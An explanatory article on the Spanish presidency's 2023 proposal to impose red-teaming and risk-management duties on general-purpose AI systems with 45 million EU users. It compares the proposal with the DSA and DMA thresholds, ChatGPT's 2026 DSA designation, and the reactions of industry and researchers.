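# The Spanish presidency's 2023 proposal to regulate general-purpose AI systems with more than 45 million EU users

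## Background: the AI Act talks of 2023 and the EU's existing user thresholds

In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, proposed special duties for providers of general-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users in the EU. The proposal was part of the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. It would have covered systems with 45 million registered end users or 10,000 registered business users, though the presidency put both figures in square brackets, which usually mark points that are still open in EU drafts. The final Act, in force since August 2024, relies mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model and keeps user numbers only as a secondary criterion.

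Two EU laws of 2022, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, already used a threshold of 45 million EU users to identify the largest online services.

### A law about uses, and products without a fixed use

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set demanding requirements for "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and border control. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) had to meet standards for data quality, draw up technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Most other systems faced light duties or none.

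This design works when someone can state in advance what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants has one purpose, and the law can attach duties to that purpose. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, has no single purpose. One person can use it to draft a birthday speech, and an employer can use it to compare job applicants. A law that regulates systems only by their use must place the duties either on the employer, who cannot inspect or retrain the system, or on OpenAI, which did not choose that use.

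Governments had seen that general-purpose AI would be difficult to regulate before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the problem. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace the early drafts through three Council presidencies. The Commission's proposal contained no rules on general-purpose AI. In 2021, Slovenia added an article that left such systems outside the Act unless someone sold or used one for a regulated application. France then proposed some obligations for general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as components of them, and the Czech presidency proposed that these systems meet all the high-risk requirements.

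The distinction between a model and a system was central to the later negotiations. GPT-4 is a model, a trained neural network that can do many distinct tasks. ChatGPT is a system, a public product that OpenAI made by combining its GPT models with a chat window, user accounts and other software. Another company can pay for access to GPT-4 and build a tutoring app on it. The app is a second system on the same model, and the drafts call its maker a "downstream provider". In 2023 negotiators called models like GPT-4 "foundation models"; the final Act calls them "general-purpose AI (GPAI) models". A GPAI system is a product built on one. People sign up for systems, so a count of users describes a system most directly, whereas training computation is a property of the underlying model.

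### The opening positions of Council and Parliament

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, unanimously adopted its negotiating position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Article 4b of the Council's text dealt with general-purpose AI systems that customers might use as high-risk systems or build into them. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) gives the example of image-recognition software that a customer later integrates into live facial recognition.

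Some of the high-risk requirements would then apply to the general-purpose product as well. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), the Council left the details of how they would apply to a later implementing act, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation and assess the impact, taking account of technical feasibility and the chain of companies between the developer and the final user.

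Business groups disliked even this. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and predicted that Europe would lose access to such systems in high-risk areas. The first point has some force, since Article 4b imposed duties based on what a customer might do with a product. But BusinessEurope also asked for a study of how to divide responsibilities and information fairly along the supply chain, and the need for such a division was the main argument for regulating the original developer.

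The European Parliament confirmed its own position on 14 June 2023, after half a year in which ChatGPT had dominated public discussion of AI. Article 28b of that position put duties on the providers of all foundation models, whatever the risk category of the eventual application. The duties applied before anyone built the model into a product, and the Parliament wrote them into the Act itself, which left less for the Commission to decide later. The Spanish presidency compared this position with the Council's in a note of 28 November 2023 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It judged that the two positions shared the same concerns but regulated different parts of the value chain. Neither position based any duty on a system's number of users.

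### The trilogues of 2023

An EU regulation such as the AI Act becomes law only when Parliament and Council adopt the same text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, closed negotiations that include the Commission. The Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months, negotiates for all the governments. Spain held it from July to December 2023. The presidency cannot commit the other governments on its own authority, so when it wants to offer Parliament something outside the general approach, it asks the member states' ambassadors, who meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives, for a revised mandate.

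The presidency set out the calendar in an earlier note dated 17 October 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023).

| Trilogue | Matter |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | The three institutions stated their priorities, immediately after the Parliament's vote |
| 18 July 2023 | Agreement on some less disputed parts and compromise on most of the chapter on support for innovation |
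| 2–3 October 2023 | Further less disputed parts; no agreement on how to classify systems as high-risk, on the list of high-risk uses, or on the Act's scope |
| 24 October 2023 | High-risk classification again, with a first discussion of possible compromises on foundation models and GPAI systems |
| From 6 December 2023 | The fifth round, which produced the political agreement |

The presidency proposed the user threshold for the fourth of these meetings. An annex to the October note outlined possible compromises, called "landing zones", without legal text. One of them was the tier for "GPAI systems at scale". The presidency asked the ambassadors for early feedback. It planned to discuss the outlines with the Parliament on 24 October, have officials turn them into legal text, and only then request a revised mandate for December. The member states had therefore not approved the tier when Spain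 put it forward.

Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at about February 2024, because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and European elections were due in June. In November 2023 the talks nearly broke down over whether to have binding rules for foundation models.

### The Digital Services Act: 45 million active recipients

The DSA governs online intermediaries, which are services that transmit, store or publish material supplied by others. Its duties increase in steps, and the heaviest apply to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Under the legal text published by the Council of the EU (2022), both categories require an average of at least 45 million monthly active recipients of the service in the Union.

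Recital 76 of the Digital Services Act equates 45 million users with 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust that number if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The change has been much smaller so far. In its review of the threshold, *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the Commission found an increase of 2.7 million people.

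A person becomes an "active recipient" by engaging with the service at least once in the period, and seeing or hearing something on it is enough. The count therefore includes people who watch videos without an account and excludes account holders who never return, so active recipients and registered users are not necessarily the same (recital 77). Where possible, the provider should count a person only once even if they visit both the website and the app. It may leave out bots if it can do so without extra tracking, and it averages the monthly figures over six months, which reduces the effect of a sudden spike.

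Providers of platforms and search engines count their own users. They had to publish their first figures by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page. The Commission and the national regulator in the provider's home country can demand a newer figure and an explanation of how it was calculated.

A service with more than 45 million users enters the top tier only when the Commission designates it by a formal decision. The Commission may base that decision on the published user number, data it has requested, or any other available information, so a provider cannot prevent designation by declining to publish. If the Commission relies on anything beyond the published figures, it gives the provider ten working days to respond. The special duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the decision. The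 Commission withdraws the designation once the service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

The designation procedure was new when the Spanish presidency wrote its paper. Lacourt (2023) reported in *DSA* that the Commission made its first designations, of 17 platforms and two search engines, on 25 April 2023. To be designated, a service must have a large audience and also be an online platform or a search engine in the legal sense. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, but the Commission did not designate it as a search engine until 31 August 2026, after a debate over whether it fitted that category.

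Designation brings a yearly cycle of risk management. The provider must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service, at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The DSA groups these risks under four heads:

- the spread of illegal content;
- effects on fundamental rights;
- effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
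- effects on public health, minors, physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

The AI Act later used the same phrase more narrowly, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

After the assessment, the provider must take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks, such as changing its interface, content moderation or algorithms. It must pay for an independent audit every year and set up a compliance function that is separate from its operational business and has direct access to management. It must also give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Services that carry advertising must keep a public, searchable archive of their ads, and platforms with recommender systems must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach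 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act*.

### The Digital Markets Act: 45 million end users and 10,000 business users

The second law is meant instead to keep digital markets open to competitors. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need in order to reach customers. The law lists ten kinds of service that can make a company a gatekeeper, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

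Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway if, in the last financial year, it had both at least 45 million monthly active end users in the Union and at least 10,000 yearly active business users established there. A business user is someone who offers goods or services to end users through the platform. For operating systems and virtual assistants, the law's annex counts the developers who offered software for them during the year. The October 2023 paper used the same two numbers and also described its business users as developers, but joined the numbers with "or" instead of "and".

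In addition to having enough users, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the internal market and an entrenched position. The Commission presumes a significant impact if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and had either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. It presumes an entrenched position if the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

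A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. It may argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper despite meeting them. The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, after a market investigation. Once designated, gatekeepers have six months to comply with rules of conduct. For example, they may not combine personal data from different services without consent, or stop business users from offering better prices elsewhere. These rules protect customers and competitors but do not require the company to look for dangers in its own product.

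### Why lawmakers tie duties to reach

The two laws use the same number for different reasons. In the Digital Markets Act, a large audience and many dependent businesses are evidence of market power. The DSA's reasoning, which is closer to the Spanish presidency's, is that a flaw does more damage in a service that a tenth of the population uses than in a small one, and can affect people in many member states at once. Recital 76 adds that the strictest duties should be proportionate to a service's impact on society. A high threshold also spares small companies the cost of audits and compliance staff.

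Reach also has a practical advantage, because a regulator can apply it without first deciding which business models are dangerous. The Commission emphasized this in its 2025 review. It concluded that the threshold was well calibrated, based on the number and variety of designated services, which ranged from social media to app stores and pornography sites. A stricter test would compare the harm done by services just above the threshold with the harm done by those just below it.

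The DSA's reasoning is partly about how content spreads. Its recitals describe illegal material spreading quickly through accounts with a wide following, and recommender systems amplifying disinformation. A chatbot mostly answers one person at a time, so this argument applies less well to chatbots than the simpler argument about audience size.

A user threshold also takes effect late. The shopping platform Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, the European Commission designated it about a year later, and the extra duties did not start until four months after that. By October 2024, Temu had about 93.7 million monthly users in the EU, more than twice the threshold. The Commission nevertheless cites the case as proof that the system can keep up with fast growth.

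## How the tier for widely used systems would have worked

The Spanish presidency described the tier for "GPAI systems at scale" in less than a page of the Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023. The idea was still at an early stage. The presidency offered only "landing zones" for general-purpose AI, and much of their wording is tentative ("one could consider", "further consideration is needed"). For the testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, the same note included draft articles set beside the Parliament's and the Council's versions.

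The idea of graduated duties seems to have come from the Commission. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), citing the news service Contexte, the Commission suggested it orally at the trilogue of 2–3 October. Providers of foundation models would follow practices such as documentation and testing, and the negotiators would consider heavier obligations, such as outside audits, for a second tier. A European Parliament official cited by TIME also credited the Commission with a two-tier approach. The presidency's note has three tiers, so it is unclear from these accounts who first thought of basing a tier on the number of users.

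### Two tiers for models and one for products

The first two tiers of the proposal would have applied to models, and the third, for widely used systems, to products built on those models. The European AI Forum, an industry group, described the plan as "three-tiered" in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), though that term suggests a single scale with widely used systems at the top.

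| | All foundation models | Very capable foundation models | GPAI systems at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Training compute above a threshold, which the note leaves without a number | [10,000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users |
| Main duties | Document the model and its training, evaluate it, inform downstream providers and let them test it | The same, plus external red-teaming and a system for assessing and mitigating risk | External red-teaming and a system for assessing and mitigating risk |
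| Way out | None | The provider shows that the model is not very capable | The provider shows that the system lacks the risks of wide adoption |
| Reach below the threshold | Not applicable | The AI Office may include a model, notably after an investigation | Possible, if measures at model level cannot deal with the risks |

A company could therefore have fallen into several tiers at once. OpenAI would have had to document each of its GPT models, meet the extra duties for any very capable model, and meet the at-scale duties for ChatGPT if it had enough registered users. A company that built a popular general-purpose assistant on another firm's model would have faced only the at-scale duties. A tutoring app with 50 million users would presumably have escaped the tier because it serves only one purpose.

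The presidency also proposed some duties that did not depend on size, and the third tier would have added to them. Every provider of a GPAI system would have to declare whether customers could use it for high-risk purposes. A provider that ruled out such uses would have to detect and prevent them, and one that allowed them would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each use. Providers of systems that generate content would have to make the output detectable as artificial.

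### Registered users, developers and downloads

The presidency gave one reason for the tier, that general-purpose systems used at scale "may bring about higher risks due to their wide adoption". It cited no study and gave no example of a harm that grows with the number of users. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier.

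A system would have entered the tier once it had [10,000] registered business users, whom the presidency equated with developers, or [45 million] registered end users, "as appropriate". The presidency did not say how to decide which count was appropriate. The choice probably depended on how a company sold its system. ChatGPT's provider deals directly with end users and can count their accounts. Another company may offer its system only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the provider's computers. That company can count the developers who register with it, but the people who use the developers' products usually register with the developers, if at all.

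The presidency called the calculation of user numbers "straight-forward" for systems provided through an API. Developers are easy to count because they need accounts, but end users are harder to count because several developers may each count the same person.

For systems provided through a "library", the presidency conceded that a method for counting users still had to be developed. It did not define the word, but the contrast with an API suggests software that customers download and run on their own machines. The provider then has no list of accounts, and the number of downloads is a poor substitute, because a firm could serve millions of people from one download and one person could download the same system many times. The Commission would have set the counting method later, in implementing acts.

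The thresholds of 10,000 registered developers and 45 million users also represent very different amounts of use. They would be equivalent only if developers served an average of 4,500 people each, with no overlap. Many registered developers may never release a product, so a small company with a popular API could have reached 10,000 accounts long before many people used its system.

### A pair of numbers from the Digital Markets Act

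The presidency did not explain where either number came from. Both probably come from the Digital Markets Act, because they match its thresholds and the DSA has no threshold for business users.

If the presidency did borrow the numbers from the Digital Markets Act, it made the test easier to meet. Reaching either number would have put a system in the AI tier, with no minimum period, and the proposal counted registered users, while the Act counts active users.

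The European Commission's list of services designated under the DSA, for example, gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in active users a month and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out site visits. A count of registered users would leave out the logged-out visitors but include dormant accounts, which neither figure covers. The presidency set no rule for inactive or duplicate accounts, or for the period over which a provider should count users.

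### Exemptions and smaller systems

A provider above the threshold could have asked for an exemption by demonstrating that its system "does not pose the specific risks associated with a wide adoption of GPAI systems". A company with 12,000 registered developers might have argued that few of them had built anything and that hardly anyone used the results. But the presidency never listed the risks specific to wide adoption, so a provider would not have known exactly what it had to disprove. The presidency also did not name the body that would decide, though the AI Office is the obvious candidate.

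The presidency also suggested that negotiators consider extending the duties to systems below the threshold if these posed risks that measures at the level of the underlying model could not adequately address. For example, a provider might give an ordinary model access to users' email and bank accounts, creating dangers that the model's developer never faced. The passage has the words "very capable" in brackets before "model", so it is unclear whether the extension would have covered systems built on less powerful models.

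These two provisions would have made the user count a presumption that evidence could overturn in either direction, much as under the Digital Markets Act.

### Red-teaming, risk management and the AI Office

The first duty was regular external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, so that the provider can fix the weaknesses they find. Every foundation model provider would have had to document its internal red-teaming, while a provider of an at-scale system would have had to bring in outside testers and submit their results to the AI Office.

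These outsiders would have been "vetted red-testers", independent specialists and organisations whose expertise the AI Office had checked. The office would have listed them in a register that providers could consult. The presidency modelled the scheme on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must prioritise. The presidency did not say who would pay the testers, how often "regular" testing had to take place, or whether providers could choose which vetted testers to use.

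The second duty was to set up a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including possible systemic risks. Elsewhere in the note, the presidency gave examples of systemic risk: danger to life or public health at large, and damage to democratic processes through massive disinformation.

The presidency wanted both duties to apply to very capable models before release. It set no such deadline for at-scale systems, and could hardly have done so, because a product gains its users after release. As under the DSA, the duties would have applied late to a fast-growing system, unless the negotiators had used the extension to smaller systems. The presidency did not say how soon a provider would have to comply after crossing the threshold, or what would happen if its user numbers later fell.

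A new AI Office inside the Commission would have enforced the rules for foundation models and at-scale systems, while national market surveillance authorities continued to supervise AI systems in general. The Office would have had the power to request documents, organise compliance controls with independent auditors, and investigate after an alert. The proposal's list of duties for at-scale systems does not mention compliance controls, but its passage on the Office applies them to those systems.

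The Office could also have taken corrective action, "including suspension of the model as a last resort". This wording fits the first two tiers better than the third, because suspending a model over a fault in one popular chatbot would also have stopped every other product that depended on that model. The presidency did not mention suspending a system without its model, and its list of powers did not include fines. It suggested that providers of very capable models and at-scale systems might pay levies to cover the Office's extra staff.

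### Who fixes a fault: the model's provider or the system's?

The second and third tiers both required red-teaming and risk management. The largest gap in the proposal, which the presidency acknowledged, was that it had not worked out how risk mitigation for a system should fit with risk mitigation for the model inside it.

Suppose one company sells access to a very capable model and another uses it to run an assistant with 50 million registered users. Testers find that the assistant will write convincing false news reports about an election. The assistant's provider can filter requests and answers but cannot retrain the model. The model's provider can retrain it but may know little about how people use the assistant. If both are responsible for mitigation, each may leave the expensive repair to the other. When one company provides both the model and the assistant, as OpenAI does, the main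 danger is duplicated work.

The presidency provisionally proposed placing some risk management requirements at both levels, while avoiding a disproportionate burden on smaller companies. Providers would discuss best practices and draw up codes of conduct that set out how to comply. The presidency also left open where to place guardrails against illegal or harmful output. These would have had to cover both misuse by people and output that systems produced autonomously.

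### A real 45-million-user test: ChatGPT under the DSA

The Commission has since applied a 45-million-user threshold to an AI product under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had all declared that they reached the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, calls ChatGPT the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules.

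OpenAI's declared figure covers only ChatGPT search, the functions that search the web. Search Engine Land reported an average of 41.3 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to 31 March 2025, just below the threshold and up from 11.2 million in the preceding period. On 22 October 2025, OpenAI published a figure nearly three times as high, 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported about 159 million the following April. The Commission's list showed 159.1 million on the day of designation, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) records, with a note that this did not mean the Commission endorsed the provider's method of counting. The latest figure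 on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

The Spanish tier would have required different numbers. These leave out people who chat with ChatGPT without searching the web, measure monthly activity instead of registrations, and do not show how many developers build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also cautions that it calculated the average solely for the DSA and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls ChatGPT's search users "only a slice" of its EU user base, so ChatGPT had very probably passed 45 million registered end users by the time of its designation, though the published figures cannot show when.

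#### Ten months to classify a chatbot

The designation came a little over ten months after the publication of the 120.4 million figure because it was unclear whether the DSA covered such a product. In April 2023, a Commission official thought future AI legislation was more likely than the DSA to cover systems like ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. After OpenAI published its figure in October 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models needed analysis "on a case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported.

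The legal question, set out in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), was whether a service that composes answers instead of returning a list of links is an "online search engine". In February 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the Parliament that the Commission aimed to settle this in the first quarter (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*), but it took five months longer. The Commission eventually reasoned that ChatGPT responds to users' queries "including by searching the web", which makes it a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a classic search engine.

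The Spanish tier would have avoided this dispute, because ChatGPT is clearly a general-purpose AI system. But OpenAI might have contested the method of counting accounts or applied for an exemption, and the presidency set no deadline for deciding either matter.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, more than fourteen months after it published a figure above the threshold. Penalties can take longer. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, almost two years after designating it, according to PPC Land's chronology.

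#### The duties that overlap, and those that do not

The DSA requires OpenAI to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its service, which was one of the two duties in the proposed tier. The DSA's annual independent audit also resembles the compliance controls in the presidency's plan, but the provider pays for the audit, whereas the AI Office would have organised the controls.

The main difference between the Spanish tier and the DSA is external red-teaming. The Spanish tier would have obliged providers to admit testers vetted by a regulator and to hand over their results. PPC Land and Vermeulen and Lemoine list no such duty for services designated under the DSA, though OpenAI may use red-teaming to assess its risks. The DSA's closest equivalent is data access for vetted researchers, who can also use the data to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. The DSA also obliges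 OpenAI to keep a public archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT, which the Spanish tier would not have required.

The two regimes also differ in how much of the product they cover. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations outside the DSA's special duties. The duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but they may not apply when the user then discusses with it whom to vote for, even though misinformation could arise there too.

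Vermeulen and Lemoine interpret the Commission's authority more broadly. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission's new investigative powers extend to related systems where applicable. Under the Spanish proposal, the distinction between functions would have mattered much less, because the provider's duties would have covered the whole GPAI system, whether or not it searched the web to answer a question.

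## How governments, companies and researchers reacted

Companies began responding to the idea of tiers before it became public on 17 October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, obtained company papers through freedom of information requests for its investigation *Byte by byte* (2023). In one dated 13 October, Microsoft asked the negotiators to focus on "only the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Microsoft was addressing the tiers for models, as most participants did over the next two months. Google was the main exception. A few days after Microsoft's paper, it sent governments one that discussed the user threshold directly.

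### Google's case against counting users

In its paper, Google recommended that the negotiators reject the tier for GPAI systems at scale, which was based on user numbers. It did not recommend rejecting the tier for advanced models, although Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the company wanted to get rid of that tier. Google did oppose using training compute to identify very capable models. If the negotiators insisted on an extra tier, it wanted them to define it by what models could do.

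Its main objection was that the number of users is a poor guide to risk. A system with few users can have large effects if those users make decisions in a critical sector, and people with bad intentions will look for a suitable tool whether or not it is popular. Millions of people may also use a system only for trivial tasks.

These examples show that a user count cannot establish how dangerous a system is, but it may still be useful. When a system makes mistakes at random, the expected number of people harmed is roughly the number of users multiplied by each user's chance of being harmed. Suppose a chatbot gives one user in a million dangerously wrong medical advice each week. That would mean 45 cases a week among 45 million users, but only about one every five months among 45,000. Google granted that the probability of harm from known risks "might increase with the scale of deployment",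 but argued that a system must first have harmful capabilities.

The number of users is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. If ten people use a chatbot to write malware, the damage depends on how well the chatbot does it, and one with 100,000 users may help them as much as one with 100 million. A user threshold would miss the smaller chatbot unless the AI Office could extend the duties to it, a possibility the presidency had raised. Google's example of a few powerful users is a weaker objection to the threshold, because drafts of the AI Act already treated AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, however few people used it.

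Providers above the threshold would only have had to test their systems and manage risks, and they could have applied for an exemption if people used their systems just for trivial things. But Google was right that the presidency had not identified any specific risk from widely used systems, which made it hard to judge what duties were proportionate.

Google also had three practical objections: user numbers change over time, a company learns them only after release, and nobody can count a model's users because many other companies build the model into their own products.

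The negotiators could have dealt with changing user numbers by adopting the DSA's rules on averaging and on withdrawing a designation. The point about release is correct, but it matters most for duties that must be met before release, which the presidency proposed only for models. A user threshold could therefore supplement a test for models but not replace it. The presidency wanted to count the users of systems, so the difficulty of counting a model's users doesn't matter for a chatbot with its own accounts.

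Google also complained that the user tier overlapped with the tier for very capable models, a problem the presidency had acknowledged. The negotiators could have reduced the overlap by letting a chatbot's provider reuse test results for the underlying model. Dropping the user tier would have left out any widely used system that ran on a less capable model. Rules for the underlying model alone might also have missed faults that a chatbot's provider had introduced.

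Google objected to some of the duties themselves. It considered compulsory external red-teaming disproportionate because the industry had no settled standards for it, qualified testers were scarce, and the same tester might see several competitors' secrets. It suggested that providers disclose their testing methods instead of their results.

Google preferred to identify the most advanced models by testing their performance, which it compared to crash-testing cars rather than inspecting how they are made. The comparison partly weakens its case, because carmakers must pass crash tests before they can sell a new model, whereas Google opposed mandatory external testing before launch and wanted voluntary codes to settle the details of capability tests. It also admitted that few established benchmarks existed and that capability is not the same as risk, since a weaker model can be more dangerous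 in a sensitive setting. A model with fewer users can also be more dangerous in such a setting.

Benchmarks remained a problem after the Act became law. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute "for now" as an imperfect measure. It warns against relying fully on benchmarks because models soon reach the top scores, new tests keep replacing old ones, and there is no standard approach.

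In an open letter of 23 October, DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, also opposed using the number of users as a criterion. It argued that "criteria recalling the Digital Services Act and Very Large Online Platforms" do not capture the risks of an AI system's output. DOT Europe attributed these criteria to the European Commission, which is some evidence that the user threshold originated there and not with the Spanish presidency.

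### An industry proposal to sort models by openness

The European AI Forum and three AI companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, published a joint statement on 24 October, the day of the fourth trilogue. The signatories accepted tiers in principle. They described the user tier without arguing separately against it, and focused on the use of FLOPs to identify very capable models. They argued that the amount of computation had no bearing on risk, that any fixed threshold would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it.

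The signatories went too far when they denied any correlation between FLOPs and capabilities. Even Google acknowledged that capability is associated with scale if the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. Their point about updating a compute threshold is stronger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. It does not apply to a user threshold, which stays meaningful however efficient training becomes.

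The European AI Forum and its partners proposed distinguishing between open and closed models instead. Every provider would have to document its model and test it internally. Providers that also published the model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Providers of closed models would also need external red-teaming, a risk management system and independent audits.

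Under this plan, a start-up with a small closed model would have faced heavier duties than a large company that published a very capable one. Publishing a model lets outsiders examine it and find its faults, but the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

On 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) repeated the objection to compute, calling tiers based on FLOPs impractical and inflexible. Three days earlier, several technology associations had complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). Industry was not unanimous. According to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted requirements for foundation models, while members of the larger association DigitalEurope opposed a two-tier regime. Small companies that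 build products on other firms' models had reason to want such requirements because they depend on the developers for information about the models.

### Stanford's proposal to measure impact

Stanford CRFM published the most detailed alternative, *Towards compromise*, on 1 December 2023. Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues proposed two tiers of foundation models. All commercial providers would publish basic information about their models. Providers of "high-impact" models would also have to report the results of internal red-teaming to the AI Office, allow independent audits and report harmful incidents. The researchers presented the plan as a possible common position for the negotiators rather than their ideal law.

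A model would enter the upper tier because of its demonstrated effect on society. The researchers listed seven possible measures and explained how someone could obtain the figures:

| Measure | Source of the figures |
|---|---|
| Customers paying for the model | The provider already knows |
| High-risk AI systems built on the model; their total users; the number of high-risk areas they cover | The EU's register of high-risk systems, if each entry names the underlying model |
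| All AI systems built on the model; their total users; queries sent to the model | Cooperation between providers and distributors, or active market surveillance |

Stanford CRFM counted users across all the products built on a model, while the Spanish presidency looked at one product at a time. If nine apps with six million users each run on the same model, each app is far below 45 million, but together they have 54 million, and a fault in the model could affect all nine. That total may count some people more than once, because one person can use several of the apps.

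This proposal also partly addressed Google's point that nobody can count a model's users. If every developer had to declare which models its product depends on, the authorities could trace where each model was in use, even if it had been released openly. The researchers compared this to scientific citations, where an author cannot track everyone who uses a paper, but a service such as Google Scholar can count the papers that cite it. The declarations would show how many products depend on a model, but the authorities would still need separate figures for how many people use each product.

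Stanford CRFM argued that tiers should reflect the scale and nature of a model's effects on EU citizens, and cited the DSA in support. It wanted the AI Office to choose the threshold and to be able to change it quickly. It did not suggest one itself because too little was known about the reach of existing models. It also allowed for other measures if there was still no satisfactory way to measure impact by 2025 or 2026. Like the Spanish user tier, a tier based on demonstrated impact would apply only after a model had spread.

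### Civil society: social impact or training compute

Many campaign groups wanted binding rules for foundation models, and several favoured tiered rules. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, accepted that duties could vary with impact but criticised how the presidency proposed to measure it. In *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp examined the presidency's later test for "high-impact" models, which referred to large amounts of training data and above-average performance. They objected that these criteria describe a model rather than its effect on society, safety or fundamental rights. They also argued that large models are not necessarily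 unsafe, nor small ones necessarily safe, because careful training can make a large model safer and a malicious user can do great harm with an average one.

The first objection applies less to a user count than to compute, because a user count at least measures how far a product has spread through society. But a person who wants to do harm can use an unpopular model just as they can use an average one. AlgorithmWatch wanted social scientists, civil society organisations and affected communities to help choose the criteria, and it wanted the Act to explicitly divide responsibility between the developers of models and the companies that deploy them.

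Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on large-scale risks, took the opposite view of compute. In *AI Act Trilogue*, Bas (2023) recommended special rules for "frontier models" trained with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^24 FLOPs, which only seven existing models exceeded. Bas argued that compute is easy to measure and correlates strongly with performance, so it can indicate which models are likely to have dangerous capabilities. Developers also know the figure before release, while there is still time for outside experts to test the model.

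Bas acknowledged that compute thresholds should be only one part of the rules, because compute becomes cheaper, some abilities do not follow it closely, and small specialised systems, for example in drug discovery, can be dangerous too. Contrary to the industry proposals, Bas wanted outsiders to carry out the tests, to avoid conflicts of interest, and opposed any exemption for open frontier models because their developers lose control of them.

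### The European Parliament and the three governments

The European Parliament had wanted the same duties for every foundation model. According to Kohn and van Neerven, its negotiators gave up this approach after the trilogue of 24 October and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful models. They still wanted the Act itself to define those models, whereas the Council preferred to leave the criteria to later rules.

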